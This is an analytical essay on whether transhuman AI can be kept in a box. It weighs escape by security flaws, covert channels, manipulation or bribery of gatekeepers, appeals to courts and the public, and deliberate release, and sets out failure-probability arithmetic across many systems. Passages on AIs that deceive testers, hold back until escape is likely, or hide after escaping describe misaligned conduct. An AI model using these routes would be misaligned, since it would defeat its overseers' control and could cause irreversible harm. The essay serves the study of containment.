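# Can every transhuman AI be kept in a box? The case that containment fails over many systems, and the case that careful institutions could hold

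## What boxing is, and why the argument turns on every system

AI boxing, also called containment or confinement, means isolating an artificial intelligence so that it can affect the world only through channels its keepers permit. The box includes the hardware, the software around the AI, the locked room, the people involved, and the rules about who may talk to the AI. Developers already run and test their models in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that are a modest kind of box. The long argument over boxing is about transhuman AI, which would be much better than the most capable humans at most kinds of thinking and therefore harder to contain.

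Nobody has fixed how far beyond human ability an AI must be to count as transhuman. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: purpose of AIs*, a message to a mailing list, pictured a "mild transhuman" with sixteen times the processing power of a human and four times the intelligence of the list's cleverest members. He placed minds he called Powers far above it. Billy Brown (1998), in *RE: Singularity: AI Morality*, had already drawn a similar line between a "merely Transhuman" AI and a superintelligence. Transhuman AI in the broad sense includes both, but the difference matters because both men gave a box some chance against the weaker kind and none against the stronger. An AI might also be dangerous without outdoing people at everything. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, pointed out that enough skill at manipulating people, attacking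 computers or making biological weapons could be enough.

The usual picture of a box comes from an imaginary conversation that Yudkowsky wrote in 2002. One speaker proposes to keep a new AI in sealed hardware with a single communications channel to its original programmers, "until we were convinced it was safe". The box is therefore a computer with a text terminal and no network connection. The person at the terminal is the gatekeeper, someone with the power to let the AI out. That power need not be official, and Yudkowsky remarked that where security is lax, a night janitor with a cellphone might be able to let the AI out.

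One reason to box an AI is that developers have to test it before they can know what goals it has. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy argued in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) that testing an AI of human ability or more may itself be dangerous. An AI that knows it is being tested has a reason to pass, whether or not it has the property being tested for, and a reason to take control of the test environment if it can. Their container therefore has to block unauthorised effects on the outside and keep the developers' observations trustworthy, with logs that the AI cannot edit, tripwires that it cannot remove, and hardware that returns to a clean state after each test.

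The other reason is to get some use out of the AI while nobody yet trusts it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an "Oracle AI", which does nothing except answer questions, and found that even this raises considerable problems of control. Isolating an AI also makes it less useful. Dan Fabulich (2000), in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, called an AI with no means of communicating just a "giant space heater". If the AI can communicate, its keepers have to decide what to do with the output. Brown asked whether they would run programs that no human understands on computers outside the vault, build machines to its designs, or act on its political advice. A useful box has to let some output through, and that output can affect the world.

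### Three ways out

In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an encyclopaedia entry on the Alignment Forum, Ruben Bloom and Multicore reduce the difficulty to whether the keepers can stop the AI from acting on the world and whether they can stop it from talking them into letting it out. Sotala adds that people might also release the AI for reasons of their own.

An AI escapes when it gains access to the world that its keepers did not intend, through its own action or their mistake. The technical worry is old. In December 1998, Brian Atkins (1998) asked the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, why containment should be so hard. His post, *Re: Singularity: AI Morality*, quoted a list of reasons that Brown had sent in answer. Brown could not think of an operating system that had never had a serious security flaw. Brown also argued that an advanced AI would need faster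 machines and more complex programs than those of 1998, which would make flaws more likely, and that it would be better than any human at finding them.

The rest of Brown's list is about people. The AI might persuade or bribe someone to open the box, or give away valuable programs that contained seeds of itself. It might convince a court that it was a person and its owners were keeping it as a slave, or win public sympathy through reporters. Courts and newspapers offer ways around the gatekeeper, since even a guard whom nobody could persuade would have to obey a judge. Fabulich made the same point about voters. He found it hard to imagine a liberal democracy keeping an AI locked up permanently while it begged for a little monitored access, just a web browser. Yudkowsky tested direct persuasion in role-playing games in which he played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. Sotala counts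 all such manipulation as escape, which seems right because the institution that keeps the AI did not intend the outcome, even if one of its members did.

A release is different because people decide to give an AI access to the world, or to give others access to the AI, so locks don't prevent it. Sotala lists several motives. A company may want the profit, or fear that a competitor will get it first. A criminal or terrorist may want to cause damage. Someone may think it wrong to imprison a mind, or be close to death and have little to lose. The keepers may also be confident, perhaps mistakenly, that the AI is harmless. Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that he himself would, in real life, let the AI out at once because he was its friend.

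In another, murky case, the AI stays in its box and runs things anyway. Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, and no employee wants to risk their job by going against it, so the keepers no longer control the channel.

### The argument about every system

These early exchanges were mostly about one AI in one building. Atkins pictured a large corporation that builds a secure facility, cut off from the Internet, with very strict procedures for the staff, and he asked whether that would not be enough. But his corporation wants its captive AI in order to beat its rivals, and the rivals presumably have the same motive. Once there are several such facilities, it no longer helps much to know that a good box can hold. All of them have to hold. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

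1. Many builders will make many transhuman AIs.
2. Each of these AIs must stay in a box until its keepers know that it is safe.
3. Every box has some chance of failing.
4. A single free transhuman AI could do harm that nobody can undo.

Boxing therefore protects the world only if it works everywhere. A laboratory's own box, even a perfect one, does not protect it from an AI that gets out on another continent. The number of systems also matters, as well as the quality of each box. The failure chance, p, is the probability that the box around one system fails during the period in question. If each new box brings at least some fixed failure chance, however small, a failure somewhere becomes likely as the systems multiply, and eventually nearly certain.

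Here p has to include all three ways out, as well as builders who never use a box. Alexey Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, calls boxing a "local solution", since some researchers may refuse to use it out of neglect or malice. Babcock and colleagues point out that a box could also be missing by accident. The first AI of human-level generality may emerge unexpectedly from an experiment designed for something narrower, which might then run without the safeguards that such an AI calls for. Where there is no box, p is one. So the average care taken across a field may matter much less than the care taken by its most careless member.

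However, the premises give no reason to expect any particular box to fail, and they don't imply when one would. "Some chance" could mean one in ten or one in a billion, and a one-in-a-billion chance per system is negligible across a few dozen systems. If this chance, p, falls fast enough from each system to the next, the total risk can stay low however many systems there are. The fourth premise also states only a possibility. An escaped AI might be well disposed, or might try something terrible and fail.

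The premises also do not make boxing worthless. Turchin believes that confinement is bound to fail eventually, but he still recommends it as an additional defence around AIs of roughly human level. He wants the box to stop anyone's AI from improving itself into a superintelligence, but does not expect it to hold one that already exists.

### Two kinds of repetition

People who worry about "repeated releases" may have either of two things in mind, and the arithmetic is different for each.

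One is the succession of systems. A developer produces an AI, then a stronger one, and its competitors do the same. Every system is a new trial of boxing, and probably a harder one, because a box that held a weaker AI for ten years has not been tested against the tricks a stronger AI might find. A good record is some evidence about the keepers' diligence, but much weaker evidence about the value of p for the next system.

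The other is letting a single system out repeatedly for use. Its keepers ask it a question and act on the answer, connect it to a tool, or open it to more customers. Turchin counts these occasions as "ticks", each with a small chance of catastrophe, and concludes that keepers should ration them. If they consult an oracle 1,000 times, and each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a disastrous error, they have about a 90% chance of avoiding one altogether. So an oracle used sparingly need not be infinitely safe. He suggests, for instance, asking it once for the code of a narrow program that can then do the work of searching for life-extending drugs.

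But one keeper's rationing does not bind the others. If ten builders each allowed themselves 1,000 questions at the same odds, and the errors were independent, the chance that all ten would avoid an error falls to about 37%. Rationing also helps only within a certain range of ability. Turchin uses IQ as a rough stand-in for ability and supposes that people could run an oracle with an IQ of 100 a billion times with no danger of it taking over the world, while one with an IQ of 1,000 would be unsafe to run even once.

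Publishing a model's learned parameters for anyone to download and run (open weights) turns one kind of repetition into the other. Everyone who downloads them becomes a keeper, whether or not they box the model.

### The case for careful institutions

The case for containment does not require a perfect box. James Rogers, whose message Fabulich was answering in 2000, thought a controlled and reasonably safe deployment was possible. He wrote that an AI has to obey the same physics and mathematics as everyone else, so its keepers could put hard limits on its computing resources until better precautions were ready. Even an AI working below its potential, he wrote, would be extraordinarily useful. A fuller version of this view relies on institutions. Laboratories, inspectors and regulators would treat a transhuman AI much as a well-run nuclear industry treats a reactor, making failures rare, learning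 from the ones that happened, and cleaning up after them. Each part of that programme answers one of the numbered premises.

One reply to premise 3 accepts that every box can fail but argues that failures can be made rare, so that p is small. Babcock and colleagues thought no existing security tool was good enough alone, but expected overlapping layers to help considerably, provided that detectors caught an AI breaking through one layer in time for someone to shut it down before it got through the next. Layers add expense and inconvenience, however, and Babcock and colleagues judged that AI researchers in 2016 were unlikely to adopt anything beyond "light" containment, about as burdensome as using a software library. Adding layers also does little if they all depend on the same few people. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, likewise considered proposals for a bigger box, such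 as a whole sealed laboratory, moot if humans cannot keep the AI in.

Recovery is a reply to premise 4, that one free AI could do irreversible harm. It means finding an escaped AI, stopping it and reversing its effects before the harm becomes permanent. Turchin makes this the last of four levels of defence, after safe design, monitoring and isolation. He borrows the scheme from nuclear power stations, where the outermost protections are the concrete shell and a 30-kilometre exclusion zone. He regards such outer protections as weaker than the inner ones.

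Learning is meant to lower p over time, so it also bears on premise 3. But nobody can learn from a failure that leaves no chance to try again. If premise 4 holds for every escape, institutions can learn only from near misses and the escapes of weaker AIs, and they must hope that the lessons carry over. Weaker AIs may well provide such lessons. Sotala describes a future in which many AIs of middling ability rebel early, despite poor odds, because each expects a rival to get ahead of it if it waits. Their rebellion would serve as a warning, but people would contain it only after catastrophic damage.

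Another reply is that the boxing may not have to last very long. Premise 2 says each AI must stay boxed until its keepers know it is safe. Rogers wanted limits only until other precautions were in place, and a box that has to hold for a year is far easier to build than one that has to hold for a century. It is less clear what would end the wait, since the AI has a reason to pass whatever test its keepers set. Governments could also challenge premise 1, that many builders will make many such AIs, by permitting only a handful of licensed facilities. But Turchin warns that preventing a dangerous AI in one place may only cause it to appear somewhere else.

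The evidence on these disputes comes from theoretical results about what a box can guarantee, experiments with human gatekeepers, studies of organisations that run hazardous operations, the containment failures that AI developers disclosed in 2026, and accidents with pathogens, nuclear weapons and spacecraft.

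## How small failure chances add up over many systems

Suppose every box has the same chance of failure, p, and the boxes fail independently of one another. One box holds with probability 1 − p. Two boxes both hold with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and N boxes all hold with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one fails is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each box has a probability p of 0.1% of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 10 systems, about 10% over 100, and 63% over 1,000. Keeping the total risk over 1,000 systems below 1% requires a p of about 1 in 100,000. When p is small, the total risk depends almost entirely on p multiplied by the number of systems, N, because the chance that every box holds, (1 − p)^N, is very close to e^(−Np). With ten times as many systems, p must be about ten times smaller to keep the total risk the same.

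The same formula applies wherever many people can each cause a shared disaster. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used it to estimate how long a civilisation would last if E people or groups each had a chance P of destroying it in any year. The median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. He counted about 180,000 scientists with five or more papers on dangerous genetic techniques over eight years, as a rough ceiling on the number of people who could exploit one. With that many, each would need to have less than about a 1 in 26 million chance per year of causing the disaster for the civilisation to have an even chance of lasting a century. Releasing an AI's weights openly could give as many people a copy. Sotos also calculated that a median survival time of 600 years shrinks to about 190 if E grows by 1% a year.

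Lowering p to a smaller constant only delays failure. In *Nuclear War*, Hellman compared nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette with a many-chambered revolver. Someone who plays once a day with 600 chambers can expect to live a hundred times as long as someone who plays with six, but still has roughly a 5% chance of dying in the first month and dies eventually. He concluded that halving the world's nuclear arsenals would leave a war just as inevitable. But that conclusion depends on p staying above some fixed level forever, and the defenders of careful institutions expect to keep lowering it.

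### When the failure chance changes from system to system

If the i-th system has failure chance p_i, the chance that no box ever fails is the product of all the terms (1 − p_i). As long as no single box is certain to fail, this product stays above zero if and only if the sum of all the p_i is finite. Because 1 − p_i is never more than e^(−p_i), the product is never more than e raised to minus the sum, so it falls to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the later p_i must be tiny, which makes 1 − p_i almost equal to e^(−p_i), and the product levels off above zero.

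So it isn't enough for p to shrink towards zero. It has to shrink fast enough. Take two fields that both start with a 10% chance of losing their first system. In one, experience brings the failure chance down as 0.1/i, and in the other as 0.1/i². The chance that no box has failed then runs as follows, with a constant p and a rising one for comparison:

| Failure chance of the i-th system | After 10 systems | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
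|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1/i | 74% | 59% | 47% | 37% |
| 0.1/i² | 85% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.001%, doubling each time | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the i-th box has a failure chance of 0.1/i, the chance that every box holds falls by about a fifth with every tenfold increase in the number of systems, and it never levels off. This happens even though the hundredth box has a failure chance of only 1 in 1,000 and the thousandth 1 in 10,000. If the failure chance is 0.1/i² instead, nearly all the danger comes from the first few systems (10%, then 2.5%, then 1.1%), and a field that gets through those is mostly safe. The optimists' case needs failure chances to fall in roughly this second way.

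The long run may be the wrong thing to worry about. If people build only 100 transhuman AIs before something better replaces boxing, the sum of the failure chances is finite, and a low starting chance can matter more than fast learning. A constant 0.1% chance of failure per system gives a smaller sum than either learning curve because it starts much lower.

But p may also rise, because each new system may be better than the last at finding flaws in its box. If experience alone would bring p down as 0.1/i², while growing capability multiplies it by i, the result is 0.1/i again, and the chance that no box has failed again falls toward zero as systems are added. Growing capability may also outweigh experience, so that p rises from one system to the next. In the bottom row of the table, the first box has a failure chance of 1 in 100,000, and the chance doubles with each new system. After ten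 systems, the field would probably have seen no failures and become confident in its boxes. After sixteen, the chance that no box has failed is below one half, and the eighteenth system is certain to get out.

I can't be known in advance which of these curves a real field would follow.

 Nobody has measured p for a transhuman AI, and the failure rates that developers measured in 2026 belong to weaker systems in sandboxes.

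### When boxes fail together

The calculation so far treats box failures as independent, like separate throws of a die. Suppose instead that there are two equally likely possibilities: boxing works perfectly and p is 0 for every system, or it has a weakness and p is 1% for every system. The chance of surviving 1,000 systems is then almost exactly 50%, because survival is certain if boxing works and nearly impossible if it doesn't. If every system instead had an independent 0.5% chance of failure, the average p would be the same, but the chance of survival would be only 0.7%.

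Uncertainty this large occurs in practice. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, describes a dispute over how often such work would cause a pandemic. One estimate was between 0.01% and 0.1% per laboratory per year. Another, which used the same data but allowed for special precautions, was once in 33 billion years. When estimates differ this much, most of the uncertainty about the total comes from not knowing which estimate is right, and very little comes from chance.

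Sotos argues that any spread in P around its average makes survival less likely. This is correct when independent actors have different values of P, since one reckless actor can undo the care of the rest, but it is wrong when all actors share the same unknown P, as the 50% and 0.7% figures show.

A common-cause failure is one flaw that breaks several boxes at once, such as a mistake by a shared supplier. If the average chance of failure per box, p, stays the same, common causes make a failure somewhere less likely because failures bunch together. But when one AI gets out, many may get out in the same week, which is surely harder to recover from. Common causes also limit how far other safeguards can reduce the total risk. If there is a 1% chance that every laboratory's isolation software has the same fatal flaw, improving the rest of the box cannot bring the total below 1%.

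Within a single box, a shared cause of failure can only make the box more likely to fail. If three independent layers each fail 1% of the time, all three fail together one time in a million. A 0.1% chance of something that defeats all three, such as a corrupt administrator, makes the box about a thousand times more likely to fail. Keepers should therefore want the layers of a box to be as different as possible, but they have reasons both for and against making the boxes different from one another.

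Risk assessors can make mistakes when they combine failure chances. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) describes an example from a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas. The US Department of Homeland Security first estimated a more than 70% chance of an escape over the laboratory's 50-year life, then cut the estimate to 0.11%. A National Research Council committee rejected the new figure, partly for its "inappropriate treatment of dependencies".

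Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, proposes putting many superintelligences in separate boxes and having them check each other's proofs that they are safe to release. The AIs must be very different and unable to communicate, so that they cannot settle on the same lie. He compares this to a professor who separates students who blame a flat tyre for missing an exam, then asks each one which tyre it was. He lists "aggregate escape risk" as a limitation, because keeping many boxed superintelligences, especially different ones, makes at least one escape more likely than working with a single system. If each box independently had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 10% for ten boxes. Negozio also suggests running several such groups in parallel for extra safety, and five groups of ten would raise that chance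 to about 39%. The checking might well prevent a mistaken release, but the extra boxes make an escape more likely, and the protocol depends on someone else having solved containment.

### The least careful builder

Real builders will not all have the same chance of failure. If 999 careful builders each have a box with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, and one careless builder has a box with a 50% chance, the chance that all 1,000 boxes hold is 49.5%. If the careful builders all halve their failure chances, that rises to 49.8%, but if only the careless builder does, it rises to 74%.

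Keeping every AI boxed is close to what economists call a weakest-link public good. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) defines this as a good that everyone gets only as much of as the smallest contributor provides, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. Boxing doesn't fit the definition exactly, because the second-worst box matters too, but the resemblance is strong when one builder is much worse than the others.

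Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models how much effort people choose to make when a system is only as reliable as its least careful member. Each person weighs the benefit of a working system against the burden of effort. Nobody gains by making more effort than the least careful person, so reliability settles at the level preferred by whoever benefits least relative to that burden. If the burden differs between people, adding more of them makes it more likely that one will find care very hard, so the system becomes less reliable as it grows. If everyone is identical, the number of people makes no difference, and they choose the level of effort that is best for the group.

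Research on weakest-link goods offers some encouragement for the institutional side, though I would not rely on it too heavily for AI. Hirshleifer found that people undersupply these goods less than ordinary public goods, presumably because nobody can count on others to make up for their own slacking. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this prediction with volunteers and strongly confirmed it.

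A builder who thinks a free AI would be harmless sees no benefit in a box, and in Varian's model that builder determines the level of safety for everyone.

Varian's remedy is a negligence rule. A court sets a standard of care, and anyone who falls below it pays the others for the costs of a failure. Charging whoever caused the failure, however careful they were, does not in general produce the right amount of effort. Both rules work only if a court and a solvent defendant still exist after the failure. If the harm can't be undone, inspectors would have to enforce the standard beforehand.

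Even careful, well-meaning builders can disagree about whether an AI is safe to release. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, modelled a group in which each member can take some step alone, and does so if it seems good for everyone. Each member's estimate of the step's value is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so the step is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each member then has about a 16% chance of mistakenly judging the step good. The chance that at least one member goes ahead is about 50% with four members and about 97% with twenty.

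Nobody in this model is selfish, and the estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem occurs in reverse when any member can spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation. Keeping every dangerous AI in its box needs that kind of cooperation.

They suggest several ways to avoid the curse. Members can pool their evidence, vote, or defer to an institution. A member acting alone can ask what the step would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably. In one version of their model, each member of a group of two should act only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54, and each member of a group of four only if it exceeds 1. American microbiologists set a precedent for collective restraint in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. The pause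 held until the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975. National laws, however, may only move the problem to the level of countries, since the most optimistic country is then the most likely to permit the step.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that rational agents allow for the curse, so people are wrong to treat it as a flaw of collective action that afflicts any kind of agent. Bostrom and colleagues largely agree, but doubt that humans can do the necessary calculations. They also consider the objection that mavericks have often been right in the past. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, would not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to his colleagues. They reply, in part, that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. The curse is worst when a step is irreversible, as releasing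 a transhuman AI might be.

### Escapes that people recover from

The figures so far treat every escape as a disaster. Let r be the chance that people do not recover from an escape. The expected number of disasters is then N × p × r. With 1,000 systems and p at 0.1%, the expected number of escapes is one. If r is 10%, the expected number of disasters is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is about 9.5% instead of 63%. Cutting r to a tenth reduces the expected number of disasters as much as cutting p to a tenth. Whether r could be near 10% for a transhuman AI is a separate dispute. If no escape is recoverable, r is 1 and the earlier figures stand.

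Klotz and Sylvester's estimate for laboratories shows how much r can matter. They found four undetected or unreported infections among staff in 2,044 laboratory-years at registered American facilities, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one escape. They put the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic at between 1% and 30%, depending on the assumptions, so the chance of a pandemic from the ten laboratories over that period would be roughly 0.2% to 5%. Their worst case, 27%, combines the 30% with a much higher escape rate taken from the first Kansas estimate.

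People can also work on r directly. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens after one laboratory worker catches a virus resembling the original strain of SARS-CoV-2. Without routine testing, the infection grew into an outbreak of at least 50 cases in 42% of simulations. Five fairly sensitive tests a week, with isolation after a day, reduced that to 12%. One test a week reduced it to 20% under the same assumptions. Each extra day before isolation raised the odds of an outbreak by about 15%.

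An AI that can get out of a very good box may also be very good at hiding afterwards, whereas a virus is no harder to trace for having escaped from a better laboratory. If so, p and r rise together for AI, and multiplying their averages would understate the danger.

### What counts as one system

N can be the number of models, running copies, or test runs, and the choice can change N by a factor of a million. If the chance of an escape is one in a million per run and the runs are independent, a copy that runs 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of failure, and a model with 1,000 such copies has a 63% chance. These three figures describe the same danger, but mixing them leads to mistakes, such as multiplying a per-run p by the number of models.

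How to count the chances of failure depends on what causes the failure. If an escape requires an operator to make a mistake, every run is another chance, and counting the model as one system leaves out most of the risk. If an escape depends on whether the model has learned a particular trick, either all the copies have learned it or none have, so counting a million copies as a million independent trials greatly overstates the number of chances. Most real cases are probably a mixture of the two.

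### What a clean record proves

Suppose none of n boxes has failed. Statisticians can estimate an upper limit on the chance of failure with the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this rule to surgeons. If none of n patients has suffered a complication, they can be 95% confident that the chance of one is at most 3/n. If each patient has a chance p of a complication, the probability that all n avoid one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of about 3/n.

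After 1,000 trials without a failure, the chance that a given system fails, p, is probably no more than 0.3%. But if p is 0.3%, the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 systems is 95%. Keepers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound on p to 1 in 100,000, which would keep the total risk for 1,000 systems below 1%.

However, the bound is a pessimistic figure, not a best guess. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining such bounds compounds the pessimism beyond the intended 5%. Laplace's less pessimistic method treats every value of p as equally likely before the trials begin. After 1,000 trials without a failure, it puts the chance that the next trial fails at about 1 in 1,000, and the chance that the next 1,000 all succeed at about 50%.

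Both methods require independent trials and a constant p, conditions that O’Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a statistics textbook, states for the rule of three. A thousand boxes with the same hidden flaw are not a thousand independent tests. The record must also be complete, because an escape that nobody noticed would be counted as a successful containment. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for a harm before drawing conclusions from its absence.

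Yudkowsky discussed whether p stays constant in a 2013 conversation about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked. *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is a transcript of it. The conversation was about how to tell whether an AI will behave well, rather than about boxing, but the same problem arises. Yudkowsky said that 10,000 trials in simulation followed by one in the real world do not make the last trial "an independent draw from the same relevant distribution". Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, suggested that Yudkowsky did not trust statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky answered that he trusted them for what they actually guarantee. If someone drew 1,000 times without a failure from a barrel whose contents really were independent and identically distributed, he would trust the next draw to have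 less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. That is about Laplace's figure, and lower than the bound given by the rule of three.

Yudkowsky gave an example of a trial that differs from the earlier ones. An AI makes people happy because it has no other way to make them smile, and it passes 10,000 tests. Then it becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly and covers everything in smiley faces, which makes nobody happy. Steinhardt found this AI extraordinarily dysfunctional. He argued that things change all the time, and that a system unable to cope with change would break down long before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the AI had pursued the same goal throughout and had not broken down; the programmers had misunderstood its goal. He also expected many things to change at once on the way from subhuman intelligence to superintelligence.

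Steinhardt's point carries over to boxes in part. We have more reason to trust a box against the next AI if it has held against many different AIs and kinds of attack than if it has passed the same test 10,000 times. If capability rises in small steps, each new system resembles the last, and the record remains a fair guide for a step or two. Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if AI disasters were going to grow gradually, so that people could plot them on neat charts, but he did not expect that. A boxed AI also differs from a barrel because it may hold back until it has a good chance of getting out, which would make the early trials look better than the later ones.

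Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said during the conversation that everyone accepted that a general AI would be far harder to predict than a Mars rover, but they disagreed about whether to respond by trying harder for formal proofs or by thinking in more statistical terms. Steinhardt agreed with this summary. The statistical approach is hard to apply to boxing the first transhuman AI, because its keepers will have no clean trials with anything like it, let alone 300,000. To claim a failure chance of 1 in 100,000, they will have to argue for it from the way the box is built.

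## Whether a box can be proved to hold

Ideally, keepers who rely on a box's design would have a mathematical proof that nothing can get out. Computer scientists have worked on a version of this problem for half a century. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run another person's program on confidential data without the program sending the data to that person.

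Blocking the obvious routes, such as files and messages, is fairly straightforward once the keeper has found them all. But a program can also signal through things that nobody meant for communication, which Lampson called covert channels. For instance, it might vary how heavily it loads the computer so that another program could read a message in the changes of speed.

Lampson's simplest remedy was to isolate the program completely by forbidding it to call any other program. He found this "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. The keeper therefore has to trust the operating system, list every channel and block each one. Lampson thought this possible because the channels are numerous but finite, but he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all in even a moderately complex system. Where blocking a channel would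 take too many resources, the keeper can instead limit how much information it carries.

Lampson's program has an accomplice outside who is waiting for the data. A boxed AI may have no accomplice, and a signal that nobody is looking for does little by itself. But a transhuman AI might find channels that the designers missed, and a proof that the box blocks every channel they listed would not cover those.

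### What a sealed box costs

The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He was answering Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that ratio, the AI does a year of thinking in about 32 seconds of human time, so it has more than 2,700 years to prepare for a question asked the next day.

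Speed gives the AI time to plan but doesn't widen the channel out of the box, and keepers can pause the machine while they study an answer. Vinge's objection is strongest when the keepers act on long, detailed advice that they don't fully understand, which is also when a transhuman AI would be most useful.

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a stricter box, in which developers first run advanced AIs in simulated worlds and watch how they behave. But he argued that a perfectly leakproof simulation would be impossible, or at least pointless, because anyone who observes it receives information that can affect what they do. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, repeats Chalmers's related point that an AI that knows nothing about the real world cannot help with real problems. Chalmers still thought simulated worlds were worth using for early, weaker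 AIs.

As a compromise between a sealed box and an open one, keepers could let the AI answer only yes or no. Ten answers make 1,024 possible messages, and a committee could decide in advance how to respond to each. Thirty answers make about a billion, which is too many to consider. It would be hard to persuade anyone of anything with ten such answers. But restricting how much the AI can say does not limit how much depends on each answer, and a single wrong one can do great harm if the question is whether a new reactor is safe to switch on.

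Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy's *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) includes under "heavy" containment limiting the AI to a few yes-or-no answers, running it as an encrypted computation, and putting its data centre somewhere very inaccessible. "Medium" containment, such as using specialised hardware or preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, keeps costs within the same order of magnitude. They expected developers in a race to rule out heavy containment, because anyone who used it would fall behind. Vinge had similarly argued that building rules into an AI's mind strict enough to make it safe would also make it weaker, and that competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

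Keeping the AI ignorant is also a problem if it is supposed to learn what people value. It needs information about people to do that, and Babcock and colleagues note that the same information could help it manipulate them.

### The proof that no procedure can decide containment

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle. Its proof rests on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly and in finite time for every program and every input. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

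Alfonseca and colleagues describe an AI as a program, R, that takes the state of the world, D, as its input. They define a function, Harm(R, D), that returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans and "false" if it would not. It must always finish and always be right, and it has to predict the harm without causing it. A second function, Control(R, D), blocks the program if Harm returns "true" and lets it run otherwise. The proof then goes as follows:

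1. Suppose that Harm exists and works for every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can affect nobody, and then does something that harms humans.
3. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to do the harm. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets that far. So HaltHarm harms humans if and only if T stops.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The result reveals whether T stops on input I.
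5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

Control depends on Harm, so it does not work either. To extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent AI must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no single procedure can solve the containment problem in every case.

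### What the proof leaves open

Keepers don't need one procedure that works for every program. This is the main objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. The paper gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes, which is perfectly predictable. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Even Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can fully control advanced AI, accepts that the impossibility result holds only for arbitrary programs.

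The definition of Control is also very demanding, because it requires blocking every harmful program and allowing every harmless one. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a keeper who blocks whenever in doubt. The crudest such policy is to run nothing. A better one is to run only programs that come with a proof of harmlessness, which means rejecting many harmless programs that lack one. This policy lets no harm through if the definition of harm is right, but the keepers lose whatever the rejected programs could have done for them.

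Besides, containing a program may not require judging whether it would do harm. Lampson described confinement as "not an intrinsic property of a program but a constraint" that a keeper imposes while the program runs. If a computer has no network connection, no program on it can use one, and nobody has to work out what the program would have sent. An engineer could prove that such a barrier holds against every program, including programs far cleverer than the engineer. Turing's result doesn't rule out such a proof, because the proof is about the barrier and doesn't depend on predicting what the program will do.

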